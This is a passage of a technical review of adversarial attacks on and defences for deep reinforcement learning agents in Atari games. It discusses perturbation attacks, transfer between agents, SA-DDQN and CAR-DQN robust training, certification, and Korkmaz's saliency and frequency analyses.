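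Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. At ε = 0.001, the total is 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. For a given ε, this version did the most damage. In one Pong example, it added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. The false ball might well fool a person too.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) used random noise as a control when attacking an A3C agent playing Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while noise of 0.05 or more ruined its play. A computed perturbation of 0.001 was enough to ruin it, so the agent was sensitive to the direction of a perturbation and not just its size.

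Kos and Song found that the timing of perturbations also mattered. Perturbing the screen only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was high, about 120 frames per game, did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per game. Unlike a classifier's errors, which all count the same, an agent's wrong moves do less harm when little is at stake.

### One perturbation for a whole game

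Kos and Song found that computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Tekgul and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed a single perturbation for all future games.

They recorded one game and kept the states in which the agent's Q-values differed most between actions, since a wrong move does more harm there. They then went through these states one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the agent's action, they added the smallest change that would do so and cut the result back to the permitted size. They stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the recorded states. One version applies a separate pattern to each of the four stacked frames, and another applies the same pattern to all four.

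Tekgul and colleagues tested these perturbations in Pong, Breakout and Freeway on agents trained with DQN, A2C (a relative of A3C) and PPO, which, like A2C, adjusts action probabilities directly. With changes of 0.004 per pixel, about 1/255, the four-pattern version cut every agent's score by more than half in all three games. At 0.01, it ruined the play of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. The DQN agent in Pong went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21, and even the single repeated pattern lowered its score to −19.8. Random noise of the same size had little effect.

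The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes *CopyCAT*, an attack that steers an agent with fixed perturbation patterns, one prepared for each action. Each pattern raises the average probability of its action over a set of recorded screens, so an attacker can make the agent move up, for instance, by adding the "up" pattern. According to the survey, fixed patterns are less effective than perturbations tailored to each screen, but they don't have to be computed during play.

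A pattern that works on every Atari screen probably succeeds partly because the screens are so alike. Tekgul and colleagues tried a simpler method that averages the gradients from a single game, and it worked well on Atari agents. On ImageNet photographs, which have much less in common, it fooled a classifier at most 30% of the time, while the more careful method reached 78%. So although the pattern cannot depend on where the ball is, its success doesn't establish that the network has learned a general but fragile cue for "up". A fall in the score under attack also cannot show whether the pattern predicts anything in unaltered frames.

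### What transfer between agents implies

Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations from one agent and applied them to another agent playing the same game. The perturbations did the most damage to the agent they were computed from, less to agents trained by the same algorithm from different random initial weights, and least to agents trained by a different algorithm. In most games, though, even perturbations transferred between algorithms lowered the score significantly, especially when the perturbations were larger.

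The result rules out the explanation that the perturbations only exploit quirks of one network's weights. Nakkiran showed that classifiers can have such quirks, but his perturbations almost never fooled a second network. Two agents that fail under the same perturbation must have something in common. Ilyas and colleagues would say that both rely on the same useful but fragile features of the data. The ordering that Huang and colleagues found is consistent with this account, but also with others.

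Perturbations might instead transfer between agents because all of the agents had the same layers, filter sizes and screen preprocessing, and so could share faults unrelated to the game. They might also transfer because the agents learned from the same experience. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, by Behzadan and Munir (2017), reports that over 70% of perturbations also affected a second Q-network, but that network had a similar design and had learned from the same stored frames as the first. This is closer to training two classifiers on one dataset than to comparing two agents that explored the game separately.

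Transfer can also come from features that people can see. When Huang and colleagues concentrated the change on a few pixels, perturbations transferred between algorithms nearly as well as they worked on their original target, for most games and algorithms. The false ball suggests that this happens because any agent that plays Pong well must follow the ball, however it was trained, so a convincing false ball should fool them all. Such transfer is good evidence that the agents share a feature, but people use that feature too.

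*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) reports transfer between policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An A2C policy failed on 98% of the adversarial states found for a PPO policy, but the PPO policy failed on only 13% of those found for the A2C policy. General fragility in the A2C policy explains this difference better than shared features, which should produce about equal transfer in both directions. A high rate of transfer may therefore reflect a weak target more than a shared feature.

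Attacks should therefore transfer between agents that share non-robust features, but transfer alone does not show that agents share them. In the image experiments, the decisive evidence came from new networks that learned from the perturbations how to classify unmodified images. None of the transfer results for agents has this support. These results also cover only agents that play the same game, and transfer between different games is a stronger claim that needs separate evidence.

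### A decision process with an adversary

The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it trains. Kos and Song did this with their Pong agent, and it learned to withstand the fast gradient sign method, even with perturbations of sizes not used in training. They then changed one frame along two directions and mapped which action the agent chose at each point. The agent's choices had not become smoother, since the map was at least as fragmented as before this training, with many small regions of different actions.

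Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that this simple approach usually fails against stronger attacks. They instead began by formalizing the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. This adds to an ordinary decision process an adversary that shows the agent a perturbed state ŝ, chosen from a set *B*(*s*) of permitted versions of the true state *s*. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the game continues from *s*.

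For a fixed policy π, the expected return under the worst adversary satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The agent chooses its action from the false screen ŝ, but the reward *R* and the probability *p* of each next state depend on the true *s*. Applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right values, so one can in principle compute how badly a given policy would do. Finding the best policy is harder because the adversary adapts to any policy the agent adopts.

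Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states and two actions. In state 1, action 2 earns a point and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns a point and moves the agent from one to the other. The other action in each state earns nothing. It leaves the agent in place in states 1 and 2, and sends it from state 3 back to state 1. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, regardless of the true one. With γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

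| Policy | Return from states 1, 2, 3 | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a coin every time | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |

The best ordinary policy depends on the observed state, so an adversary that falsifies the observation can make it choose the wrong action every time. The other two policies ignore the observation and lose nothing under attack. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but this one does not. To guarantee 100 from state 2, the agent must choose action 1 whatever it observes, but it then stays in state 1 forever if it starts there.

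Zhang and colleagues did not offer a way to solve the new process directly, as the follow-up *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out. They turned to a bound on the damage. The adversary can lower the expected return by at most α times the largest shift it can cause in the agent's action probabilities, where

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

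The bound suggests training agents whose actions do not shift under perturbation, but it is very loose as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no return can exceed 100. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value either keeps its action or switches completely, so the bound is useful only if no perturbation changes any action.

### The penalty in SA-DDQN

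Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the network whenever a permitted perturbation could change its preferred action, or come close to doing so:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*(s)}Q_\theta(\hat s,a)-Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*(s)),\ -c\Big\}$$

θ stands for the network's weights, and *a*\*(*s*) is the action with the highest Q-value on the clean frame. The difference *Q*(ŝ, *a*) − *Q*(ŝ, *a*\*) measures how far another action's Q-value exceeds that of *a*\* on the perturbed frame. The two inner maxima select the action and perturbation that make this difference largest. The constant *c* is a small safety margin. Once the Q-value of *a*\* exceeds every other action's by at least *c* under the worst perturbation, the frame's term stays at −*c*, and widening the gap does not lower it further. The sum runs over a batch of frames from the agent's experience.

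Suppose the network assigns 0.6 to "down" and −0.5 to "up" on a clean Pong frame, but the worst perturbation changes these values to 0.1 and 0.3. "Up" is then higher by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2. If training changes the worst-case values to 0.5 and −0.4, "up" is lower by 0.9. With *c* = 0.1, the term is then −0.1, and widening the gap further would not reduce it.

The penalty treats the action the network ranks highest as correct, so if that action is a mistake, the penalty makes the mistake more stable. It also enforces a margin between that action and the others in states where there should be none, such as when the ball has just left the agent's paddle. Training minimises the ordinary loss at the same time, which pushes against both effects.

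Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to DDQN (double deep Q-network), a version of DQN that uses two networks to avoid overestimating Q-values. They call the result SA-DQN, though other researchers call it SA-DDQN. The main practical problem is finding the worst ŝ. Projected gradient descent searches for a harmful perturbation but may miss a worse one. Convex relaxation instead computes a limit on the harm any allowed perturbation can do. In its simplest form, it starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output, ending with the Q-values. These ranges are wider than necessary, so training with them overestimates the harm a perturbation can do.

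### Scores and certificates

The table gives average scores, first without attack and then under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack that changes each pixel by at most 1/255. The RoadRunner scores for standard training come from a later test in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024). Li, Zhang and colleagues, who ran that test, are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied robust image sets.

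| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 | 41,492 / 0 |
| Attacks on half the training frames | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 | 22,944 / 14 |
| SA-DDQN, gradient search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DDQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
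| Actions certified (last method) | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

Simply attacking the agent during training made it play worse and gave it no useful protection. SA-DDQN with convex relaxation kept nearly all of its score under attack in every game, and a longer, 50-step attack did no more harm.

The last row is based on proof rather than attacks. An action is *certified* if the computed ranges show that no perturbation of up to 1/255 per pixel could change it. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in the Pong games they ran, so no perturbation of that size could have changed the results of those games. If any action is uncertified, the score is not guaranteed, because changing that action could lead to game states that nobody has checked. But an uncertified action is not necessarily fragile. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions were uncertified, yet the attack did not lower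 the score.

Certificates matter because a stronger attack cannot invalidate them, whereas it may expose weaknesses in an agent that had seemed robust under weaker attacks. For example, *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) reports an attack that directly targets the expected return and lowers Atari scores further than earlier methods, which mostly try to change the agent's action.

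A certificate covers only the stated size and kind of change. Tekgul and colleagues attacked SA-DDQN agents with larger perturbations. In Pong, the agent still won every point at 0.01 per pixel, more than twice the size it had trained for. At 0.02, its score fell to between −14.6 and −21, depending on the attack. In Freeway, the score fell less, from 30 points to about 21 at 0.05. Several later experiments found other changes that defeat adversarially trained agents.

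### Does robustness have to cost points?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers classifiers' accuracy because the classifiers give up useful non-robust features. If agents also depend on such features, adversarial training should lower their scores in games without attacks.

In the scores above, SA-DDQN with convex relaxation scored 4 points lower than standard training in Freeway and about 70 lower in BankHeist, the same in Pong, and slightly higher in RoadRunner. In a simulation of a walking humanoid robot, Zhang and colleagues found that their penalty raised a PPO agent's ordinary score from 5,271 to 6,624.

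Li and colleagues argue that there need not be any cost. They assume that a permitted perturbation never changes which actions are truly best. If *Q*\* denotes the true Q-values, as opposed to a network's estimates, then for every state *s* and every *s*′ within distance ε of it,

$$\arg\max_a Q^*(s',a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy. The proof uses a modified Bellman equation, but the idea is simple. The best ordinary policy takes the action with the highest *Q*\*. If an adversary shows it *s*′ in place of *s*, it picks an action that is best in *s*′ and therefore, by assumption, also best in *s*, so it loses nothing. No other policy can do better under attack, since this one already earns the highest return possible even without an adversary. This does not contradict the example with three states, where the adversary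 could swap states that call for different actions.

If the ideal policy is robust, real agents must be fragile because they fail to reach it. Li and colleagues blame this failure on the way Q-learning measures error. Standard training reduces an average error, which can be small even if the network is badly wrong in many thin slices of the input space. Suppose the states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the network picks the wrong action in a slice of width 0.0001 every 0.01 along the line. It is wrong in only 1% of states, but every state has a wrong one within a distance of about 0.005. An adversary who can move the input that far can always cause a mistake. Training that limits the largest error, the L∞ norm, rules out such slices. Li and colleagues prove that there is a decision process in which a small average error allows this kind of failure and a small largest error prevents it, but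 they do not prove that Atari games are like this.

Their algorithm, CAR-DQN, uses an approximation of the largest error. For each recorded move, it computes the Bellman target (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) from the clean frames. It searches for the perturbed frame on which the network's Q-value is furthest from this target, and gives more weight to the moves with the largest errors. The next table again lists scores without attack and then under attack at 1/255.

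| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 43,795 / 0 |
| Average error, L2 norm | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 30,620 / 0 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| CAR-DQN, equal weights | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326.0 / 1,316.0 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
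| SA-DDQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236.0 / 1,232.2 | 46,372 / 44,960 |

CAR-DQN matched or beat the agent trained on ordinary average error in every game except Freeway, where it lost 0.6 points. If robustness to attacks of this size unavoidably lowers scores in these games, it must lower them very little. RADIAL-DQN, an earlier defence that trains on certified bounds, scored 1,341.8 in BankHeist both with and without attack.

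The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory of why agents are fragile. The version with equal weights averages the error over moves, as ordinary training does, but still searches for the worst perturbation of each frame. It kept most of the robustness, so the improvement comes mainly from this search, which every form of adversarial training includes. Emphasizing the largest errors across moves adds a smaller improvement.

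### Where the assumption could fail

Li and colleagues show that their assumption can fail only near states where several actions tie for best or where *Q*\* jumps, and they say such states are very rare in complex tasks. This is doubtful in general. If *Q*\* is continuous, the region where "up" is best and the region where "down" is best must meet at a boundary of ties, and when inputs have thousands of dimensions, almost all of them can lie close to a boundary. For example, suppose the best action depended on whether the average of the 28,224 input values was above one half. If the values were random between 0 and 1, about 98% of inputs could reach the boundary with a change of at most 1/255 to each value. Ties are also common in Pong, where Kos and Song found that the six actions have only three distinct effects, but these ties are harmless because the tied actions do the same thing.

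The assumption is plausible for Atari at 1/255 for a simpler reason. When the ball moves by a pixel, some brightness values change by far more than 1/255, so a perturbation of that size cannot make one position of the ball look like another, and an ideal player would ignore it. The assumption fails when sensor error can hide a difference that affects which action is best. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that steers by GPS near a wall. Two positions within the GPS error may require different actions, so a safe driver would keep further from the wall than one who knew the exact position. In such cases, robustness reduces performance whatever the training method.

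The Atari tests also do not meet the proof's assumption that the agent sees the full state. The agents of Li and colleagues see one frame at a time, and a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

The sequel, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), extends the theory to PPO. It restates the assumption as a restriction on the adversary, who may now use only perturbations that leave the best actions unchanged. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but anyone applying the result must still check whether real perturbations meet this restriction.

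The thin slices in this theory are closer to Nakkiran's bugs than to non-robust features, since they are errors and predict nothing. Robustness lowers performance only slightly, which is consistent with this theory. That could also happen if a standard agent used fragile patterns that do predict the best action, and the ball and paddles carried the same information. The classifier with two measurements similarly lost little when it gave the fragile one less weight. The certified Pong agent shows that a network can win 21–0 without relying on anything that a change of 1/255 per pixel could reverse. But 21 is the highest score in Pong, so this result can't show whether the agent gave up information that would have helped it in a harder game.

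## Maps of the pixels an agent depends on

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) maps the parts of the screen that an agent's network depends on, for standard DDQN agents and for agents trained adversarially with SA-DDQN. An attack can make an agent's play collapse without revealing these parts. The paper also compares the shapes of the smallest perturbations that change each agent's action. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features and creates sensitivity to new ones. The maps differ between the two kinds of agent, but most of the difference has a simpler explanation.

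### Blacking out one pixel at a time

The main method, KMAP, takes a screen *s* from a game and sets one pixel to zero, which is black. The network computes Q-values for the altered screen, and whichever action now has the highest value is the one the agent would take. If *Z*ᵢⱼ(*s*) is the screen with the pixel in row *i* and column *j* blacked out, and *a*\* is the preferred action on the original screen, the pixel's score is

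$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{ij}(s),a)\big)$$

Both Q-values in this difference come from the original screen, and the altered screen only determines the new action. If the action stays the same, the score is zero. If it changes, the score is how much lower the network's estimated return is for the new action. The algorithm then restores the pixel, repeats the process for all 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and adds up the scores over the screens it examines.

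For comparison, Korkmaz also used HMAP, which records changes in action probabilities. A softmax function turns the Q-values into probabilities π(*s*, *a*), which are proportional to *e* to the power *Q*(*s*, *a*)/*T*, where the temperature *T* sets how much the differences count. The pixel's score is the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities:

$$H(i,j)=-\sum_a \pi(s,a)\,\log \pi(Z_{ij}(s),a)$$

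On the earlier Pong screen, the network assigns 0.6 to "down" and −0.5 to "up". We assume here that these are the only actions and that *T* is 1.

| Effect of blacking out the pixel | New Q-values, down / up | New action | KMAP | HMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / −0.5 | Down | 0 | 0.56 |
| Narrows the gap | 0.4 / 0.3 | Down | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reverses the order | 0.1 / 0.3 | Up | 1.1 | 0.75 |

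KMAP handles harmless flips well, since a flip between two nearly equal actions adds almost nothing to the map. HMAP is flawed because it gives a pixel with no effect a score of 0.56, which is the entropy of the original probabilities. Cross-entropy can never fall below that value, so no pixel scores lower.

A subtler problem is that KMAP relies on the network's value estimates for actions the agent would not normally take. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), Korkmaz made agents take their second-ranked action in a growing share of states. SA-DDQN agents lost more of their score than standard agents did, and Korkmaz infers that adversarial training makes the estimates for lower-ranked actions less accurate. This is plausible but not certain, because the second-ranked action could really be much worse, as the network estimates. If the inference is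 correct, a standard agent and an SA-DDQN agent with equal KMAP scores may lose different numbers of points.

### RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway

In RoadRunner, the standard agent's KMAP scores are highest in several rows of the screen that the agent can never enter, while the SA-DDQN agent's are highest along a column elsewhere on the screen. An agent can have good reason to depend on places it cannot reach. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle never leaves the right-hand side, but the ball spends most of the game beyond the paddle's reach. The standard agent's dependence on the RoadRunner rows would be a mistake if they displayed nothing that helps predict the return, but Korkmaz did not test this.

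In BankHeist, both agents have a similar small patch of high scores, five pixels by three, in nearly the same place. Korkmaz identifies the patch as the fuel gauge and notes that the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. Human players watch the gauge for the same reason, and an agent that ignored it would play worse. The gauge is not a non-robust feature in the sense Ilyas and colleagues meant, because anyone can see it and everyone uses it. It is so small that a single black pixel might change its reading. Korkmaz also acknowledges that adversarial training did not remove the dependence on this patch.

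Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, best supports Korkmaz's conclusion. The standard agent's high scores lie where the agent moves, while the SA-DDQN agent's form a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises that adversarial training separates an agent's weaknesses from the features that matter for playing well. That could be right, but the grid might also come from a flaw in the network rather than a feature of the game. In the design of Mnih and colleagues, the first layer moves its filters across the screen four pixels at a time, so some pixels may count for more than their neighbours at regular intervals. The grid might even follow the dashed lines between the lanes.

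### How concentrated the maps are

To compare the maps, Korkmaz divides the L1 norm of each map by its L2 norm. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* bases a measure of sparseness on the same ratio. The ratio equals 1 if only one pixel has a score above zero and 84 if all 7,056 pixels have the same nonzero score, so lower values mean a more concentrated map. The squared ratio is easier to interpret because it equals *k* when *k* pixels have the same nonzero score and the rest score zero.

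| Game | KMAP ratio, standard | KMAP ratio, SA-DDQN | Equivalent number of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 → 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 → 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 → 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 → 4 |

The drop is large in every game, but the HMAP ratios all lie between 83.9 and 84. The typical deviation from the average score is about 4.5% in the most uneven HMAP, that of the SA-DDQN agent in Freeway, and below 0.2% in the others. These maps are nearly uniform, as expected when every pixel receives the same large minimum, so they are poor evidence for any conclusion. Korkmaz also considers KMAP the better guide.

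Provided that both maps cover similar amounts of play, most pixels in Pong matter to the standard agent but not to the SA-DDQN agent, while a few matter much more to the SA-DDQN agent. The low ratio alone does not show this, because it ignores the overall size of the scores. It could also be low if the SA-DDQN agent hardly ever changed its action, leaving only a few faint pixels on its map. But Korkmaz also reports the entropy of each map after applying a softmax to the scores, which does depend on their size. In Pong, the entropy is 8.8615 for the standard agent and 8.5658 for the SA-DDQN agent, where the maximum is 8.8616. Together, the ratio and the entropy imply that no pixel on the standard agent's map scores much above 1, while the top pixel on the SA-DDQN agent's map scores at least about 5. They also imply that the total over all pixels falls from at least about 50 to less than 20.

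### A large change to one pixel, or a tiny change to all of them

Blacking out a single pixel can change its value a lot. A pixel of medium brightness changes by 0.5, more than a hundred times the 1/255 that SA-DDQN trains against. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) showed that changing single pixels can affect play. It used a genetic algorithm to search for a pixel and a new brightness for it that would change an agent's action. In Breakout, changing one pixel on selected frames more than halved the scores of agents trained by four different algorithms. In Q\*bert, changing two pixels cut a DQN agent's score from 10,000 to zero. None of these agents had adversarial training, so this kind of weakness can arise without it.

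Adversarial training can nonetheless make it worse, for a reason that has little to do with new features. Suppose a network needs a signal of 1 to choose the right action and can get it in either of two ways:

- *From one bright pixel.* The pixel has brightness 1 and weight 1. A change of 1/255 lowers the signal by 0.004, and blacking out the pixel removes all of it.
- *From 100 dim pixels.* Each has brightness 0.1 and weight 0.1. Changing each of them by 1/255 lowers the signal by 0.039, ten times as much, but blacking out one of them removes only 1% of it.

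Training against tiny changes to every pixel favours the bright pixel and leaves the network far more vulnerable to a blackout. This matches what happened to the Pong agent's map. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves a related result for one-layer classifiers. Adversarial training with an L∞ limit on the adversary, as in SA-DDQN, makes their outputs depend on fewer inputs. The paper presents this as an advantage because it makes the networks easier to explain. The proof does not cover Atari networks, which have several layers, but it makes Korkmaz's sparsity figures much less surprising.

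The same arithmetic shows that KMAP is badly suited to finding non-robust features. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe can be spread thinly over a whole image. In a linear model whose 7,056 weights all have size *m*, shifting every pixel by 1/255 in the most harmful direction moves the output by 27.7*m*, while blacking out one pixel of brightness 0.5 moves it by 0.5*m*. An agent could therefore depend heavily on such a pattern and still have an empty KMAP. KMAP also misses any pixel that is already black, including the black border described earlier, because setting it to zero changes nothing. It is much better at finding small, bright, important objects, which people tend to notice too.

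### The frequencies of the smallest perturbations

Korkmaz's other experiment avoids this problem, because it uses perturbations that may change every pixel slightly. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are broad bands of light and dark, and the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next. For a perturbation δ of an 84 by 84 screen, the strength of each wave is

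$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x,y}\delta(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/84}$$

where *u* and *v* are the numbers of cycles across the width and height of the screen. Korkmaz groups the waves by the larger of the two numbers and adds up their energy:

$$\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f}|F(u,v)|^2$$

Here *f* runs from 0 to 42. Random noise has the same average energy in every wave, and there are many more waves at high frequencies, so only about 6% of its energy lies at *f* = 10 or below.

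For each agent, Korkmaz used the Carlini-Wagner method to find the smallest perturbations that changed the agent's preferred action, then averaged the perturbations' energy at each frequency. Every pixel changed by less than 1/255. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for standard agents.

Such perturbations exist for SA-DDQN in all three games, which is odd. No attack can change a certified action, so although Korkmaz writes that the attack overcomes the certified defence within its certified size, the successes must have come from uncertified actions. Many actions in RoadRunner are uncertified, but Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their Freeway games, so Korkmaz's Freeway agent cannot have had the same guarantee as theirs. The paper gives no certification rates for its own agents.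 The experiment also doesn't require the changed action to lower the score, so some of the perturbations may come from screens on which two actions are about equally good.

Image classifiers show the same shift. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier were spread across all frequencies, while those of an adversarially trained classifier tended towards low frequencies. They also measured sensitivity by adding single waves of a fixed size to images and counting the errors. Adversarial training made the classifier much more robust at higher frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. The lost robustness matters in practice because fog and changes in contrast mostly alter low frequencies. They cite an earlier result in which adversarial training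 lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Korkmaz infers from the shift that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations. The spectrum alone cannot establish this because it shows only how sensitive an agent is to each frequency relative to the others. For example, a standard agent might change its action under a high-frequency wave of size 0.001 or a low-frequency wave of size 0.003. If adversarial training raises these thresholds to 0.02 and 0.006, the smallest effective perturbation moves from high to low frequency, even though the agent is now twice as robust to the low-frequency wave. The direct test used by Yin and colleagues could distinguish an absolute increase in sensitivity from a relative one in agents, as it did in classifiers. They also warn that a perturbation's spectrum depends on how the attacker constructs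 it.

The shift can also be read more favourably. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers to their greater reliance on low frequencies, which contain most of the information in an image. On this reading, the smallest perturbations move to low frequencies because an attacker has to alter what the network uses.

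Yin and colleagues also ran a kind of test that Korkmaz's paper lacks. They trained and tested a classifier on ImageNet photographs after filtering out all but the high frequencies. The filtered images looked almost blank, but the classifier was right more than 50% of the time, so high-frequency patterns that people can barely see do help to predict labels. When a classifier shifts away from high frequencies, it may well have given up useful but fragile features. An Atari version of this test would be harder to interpret because the ball and paddles have sharp edges, which would survive the filter as visible outlines.

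### Does adversarial training create non-robust features?

Korkmaz has repeated the claim in stronger terms. The main paper says that adversarial training "creates sensitivity towards a new set of non-robust features". The abstract of a workshop paper from the same year, *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, says that the features themselves "are created". *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper from 2024, again states that robust training learns a new set of non-robust features, but it supports this by repeating the 2021 results and adds no new test of whether the highlighted pixels predict anything.

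The main paper's wording is better because, if non-robust features belong to the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, training can only lead a network to use them, not create them. But even this version needs evidence that the pixels or waves in question meet both conditions for a non-robust feature. The fuel gauge very likely helps to predict the return, but the maps don't show that a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. Korkmaz tested neither condition for the RoadRunner rows or the Freeway grid. The low-frequency perturbations are small enough to be relevant, but they could just as easily exploit faults like Nakkiran's bugs as features.

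The word "new" also requires a comparison that the paper does not make, between standard agents that start from different random weights. Korkmaz compares a standard agent with an adversarially trained one and attributes the differences between their maps to the training method. Two standard agents might also differ, perhaps by as much as the two RoadRunner agents do. The sparsity ratio falls consistently across four games, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the locations of the sensitive pixels could easily vary from one training run to the next.

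## Directions shared across states, games and training methods

The maps and frequency measurements cover one agent and one game at a time. In the 2022 paper on shared adversarial features, Korkmaz found that a single small change to the screen often also harms agents in other states, in other games and with other kinds of training. Korkmaz infers that the Atari games themselves contain non-robust features that agents learn. No other study makes this claim about agents so directly. The harm is real and sometimes surprising, but it is much weaker evidence for such features than Korkmaz suggests.

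### A definition based on return

Korkmaz defines a high-sensitivity direction by lost return and not by changed actions, because nobody has labelled the right action in each state. Let *J*(*u*) be the agent's expected return when someone adds the vector *u* to every state it sees. A vector *v* is then a high-sensitivity direction if, for some small ε,

$$J(\epsilon v)\ll J(0)\qquad\text{but}\qquad J(\epsilon r)\approx J(0)$$

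where *r* is a random vector of the same length as *v*.

The formula adds the same *v* to every state of the episode, so a perturbation that works on only one frame will rarely qualify. The definition sets no threshold for "much less", and readers have to judge from the scores whether a loss is large enough.

### A linear policy in 7,056 dimensions

Korkmaz proves that high-sensitivity directions exist in a simple case. The agent has one weight vector for each action. It scores an action by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results, then takes the action with the highest score. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and do not point in nearly the same direction, and that the best action outscores the others by an amount within fixed limits. It also assumes that some action *b* earns nothing in many states where the best action earns a point. Under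 these assumptions, the weight vector of *b* is a high-sensitivity direction.

Suppose the actions are "up" and "down", their weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the score of "down" is 0.5 higher than the score of "up". A step of length 1 along the weight vector for "up" raises the score of "up" by 1 and does not change the score of "down", so "up" now leads by 0.5. The same step makes the agent choose "up" on every screen where "down" had the same lead, and the agent misses every ball it should have moved down for.

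A random step of length 1 barely changes the actions' scores. One frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, so the step has components along 7,056 perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to 1, so each square averages 1/7,056 and a typical component is 1/84, or about 0.012. The step changes each action's score by about that much, and changes the lead by about √2/84 = 0.017, which is a thirtieth of the 0.5 lead. For an input of four stacked frames, a typical component is 1/168.

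However, the proof does not depend on where the weights come from. Suppose that 99% of the squared length of the "up" vector lies on the black border described earlier, where the weights keep their random starting values. The border adds nothing to any score on real screens, so the assumptions of the proof can still hold. A step of length 1 raises the score of "up" by 1, with 0.99 of that coming from the border. The vector therefore meets Korkmaz's definition even though nearly all of its effect comes from pixels with no predictive value.

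A linear policy also automatically shares directions between states, since adding the "up" vector raises the score of "up" by the same amount on any screen. In 2024, Korkmaz wrote that the 2022 results reveal an "approximately linear structure" in what agents learn. The results support this reading much better than the reading about features. If a network responds almost linearly to small changes, a direction computed in one state will tend to work in others, whatever that direction consists of.

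### Moving a direction between states and games

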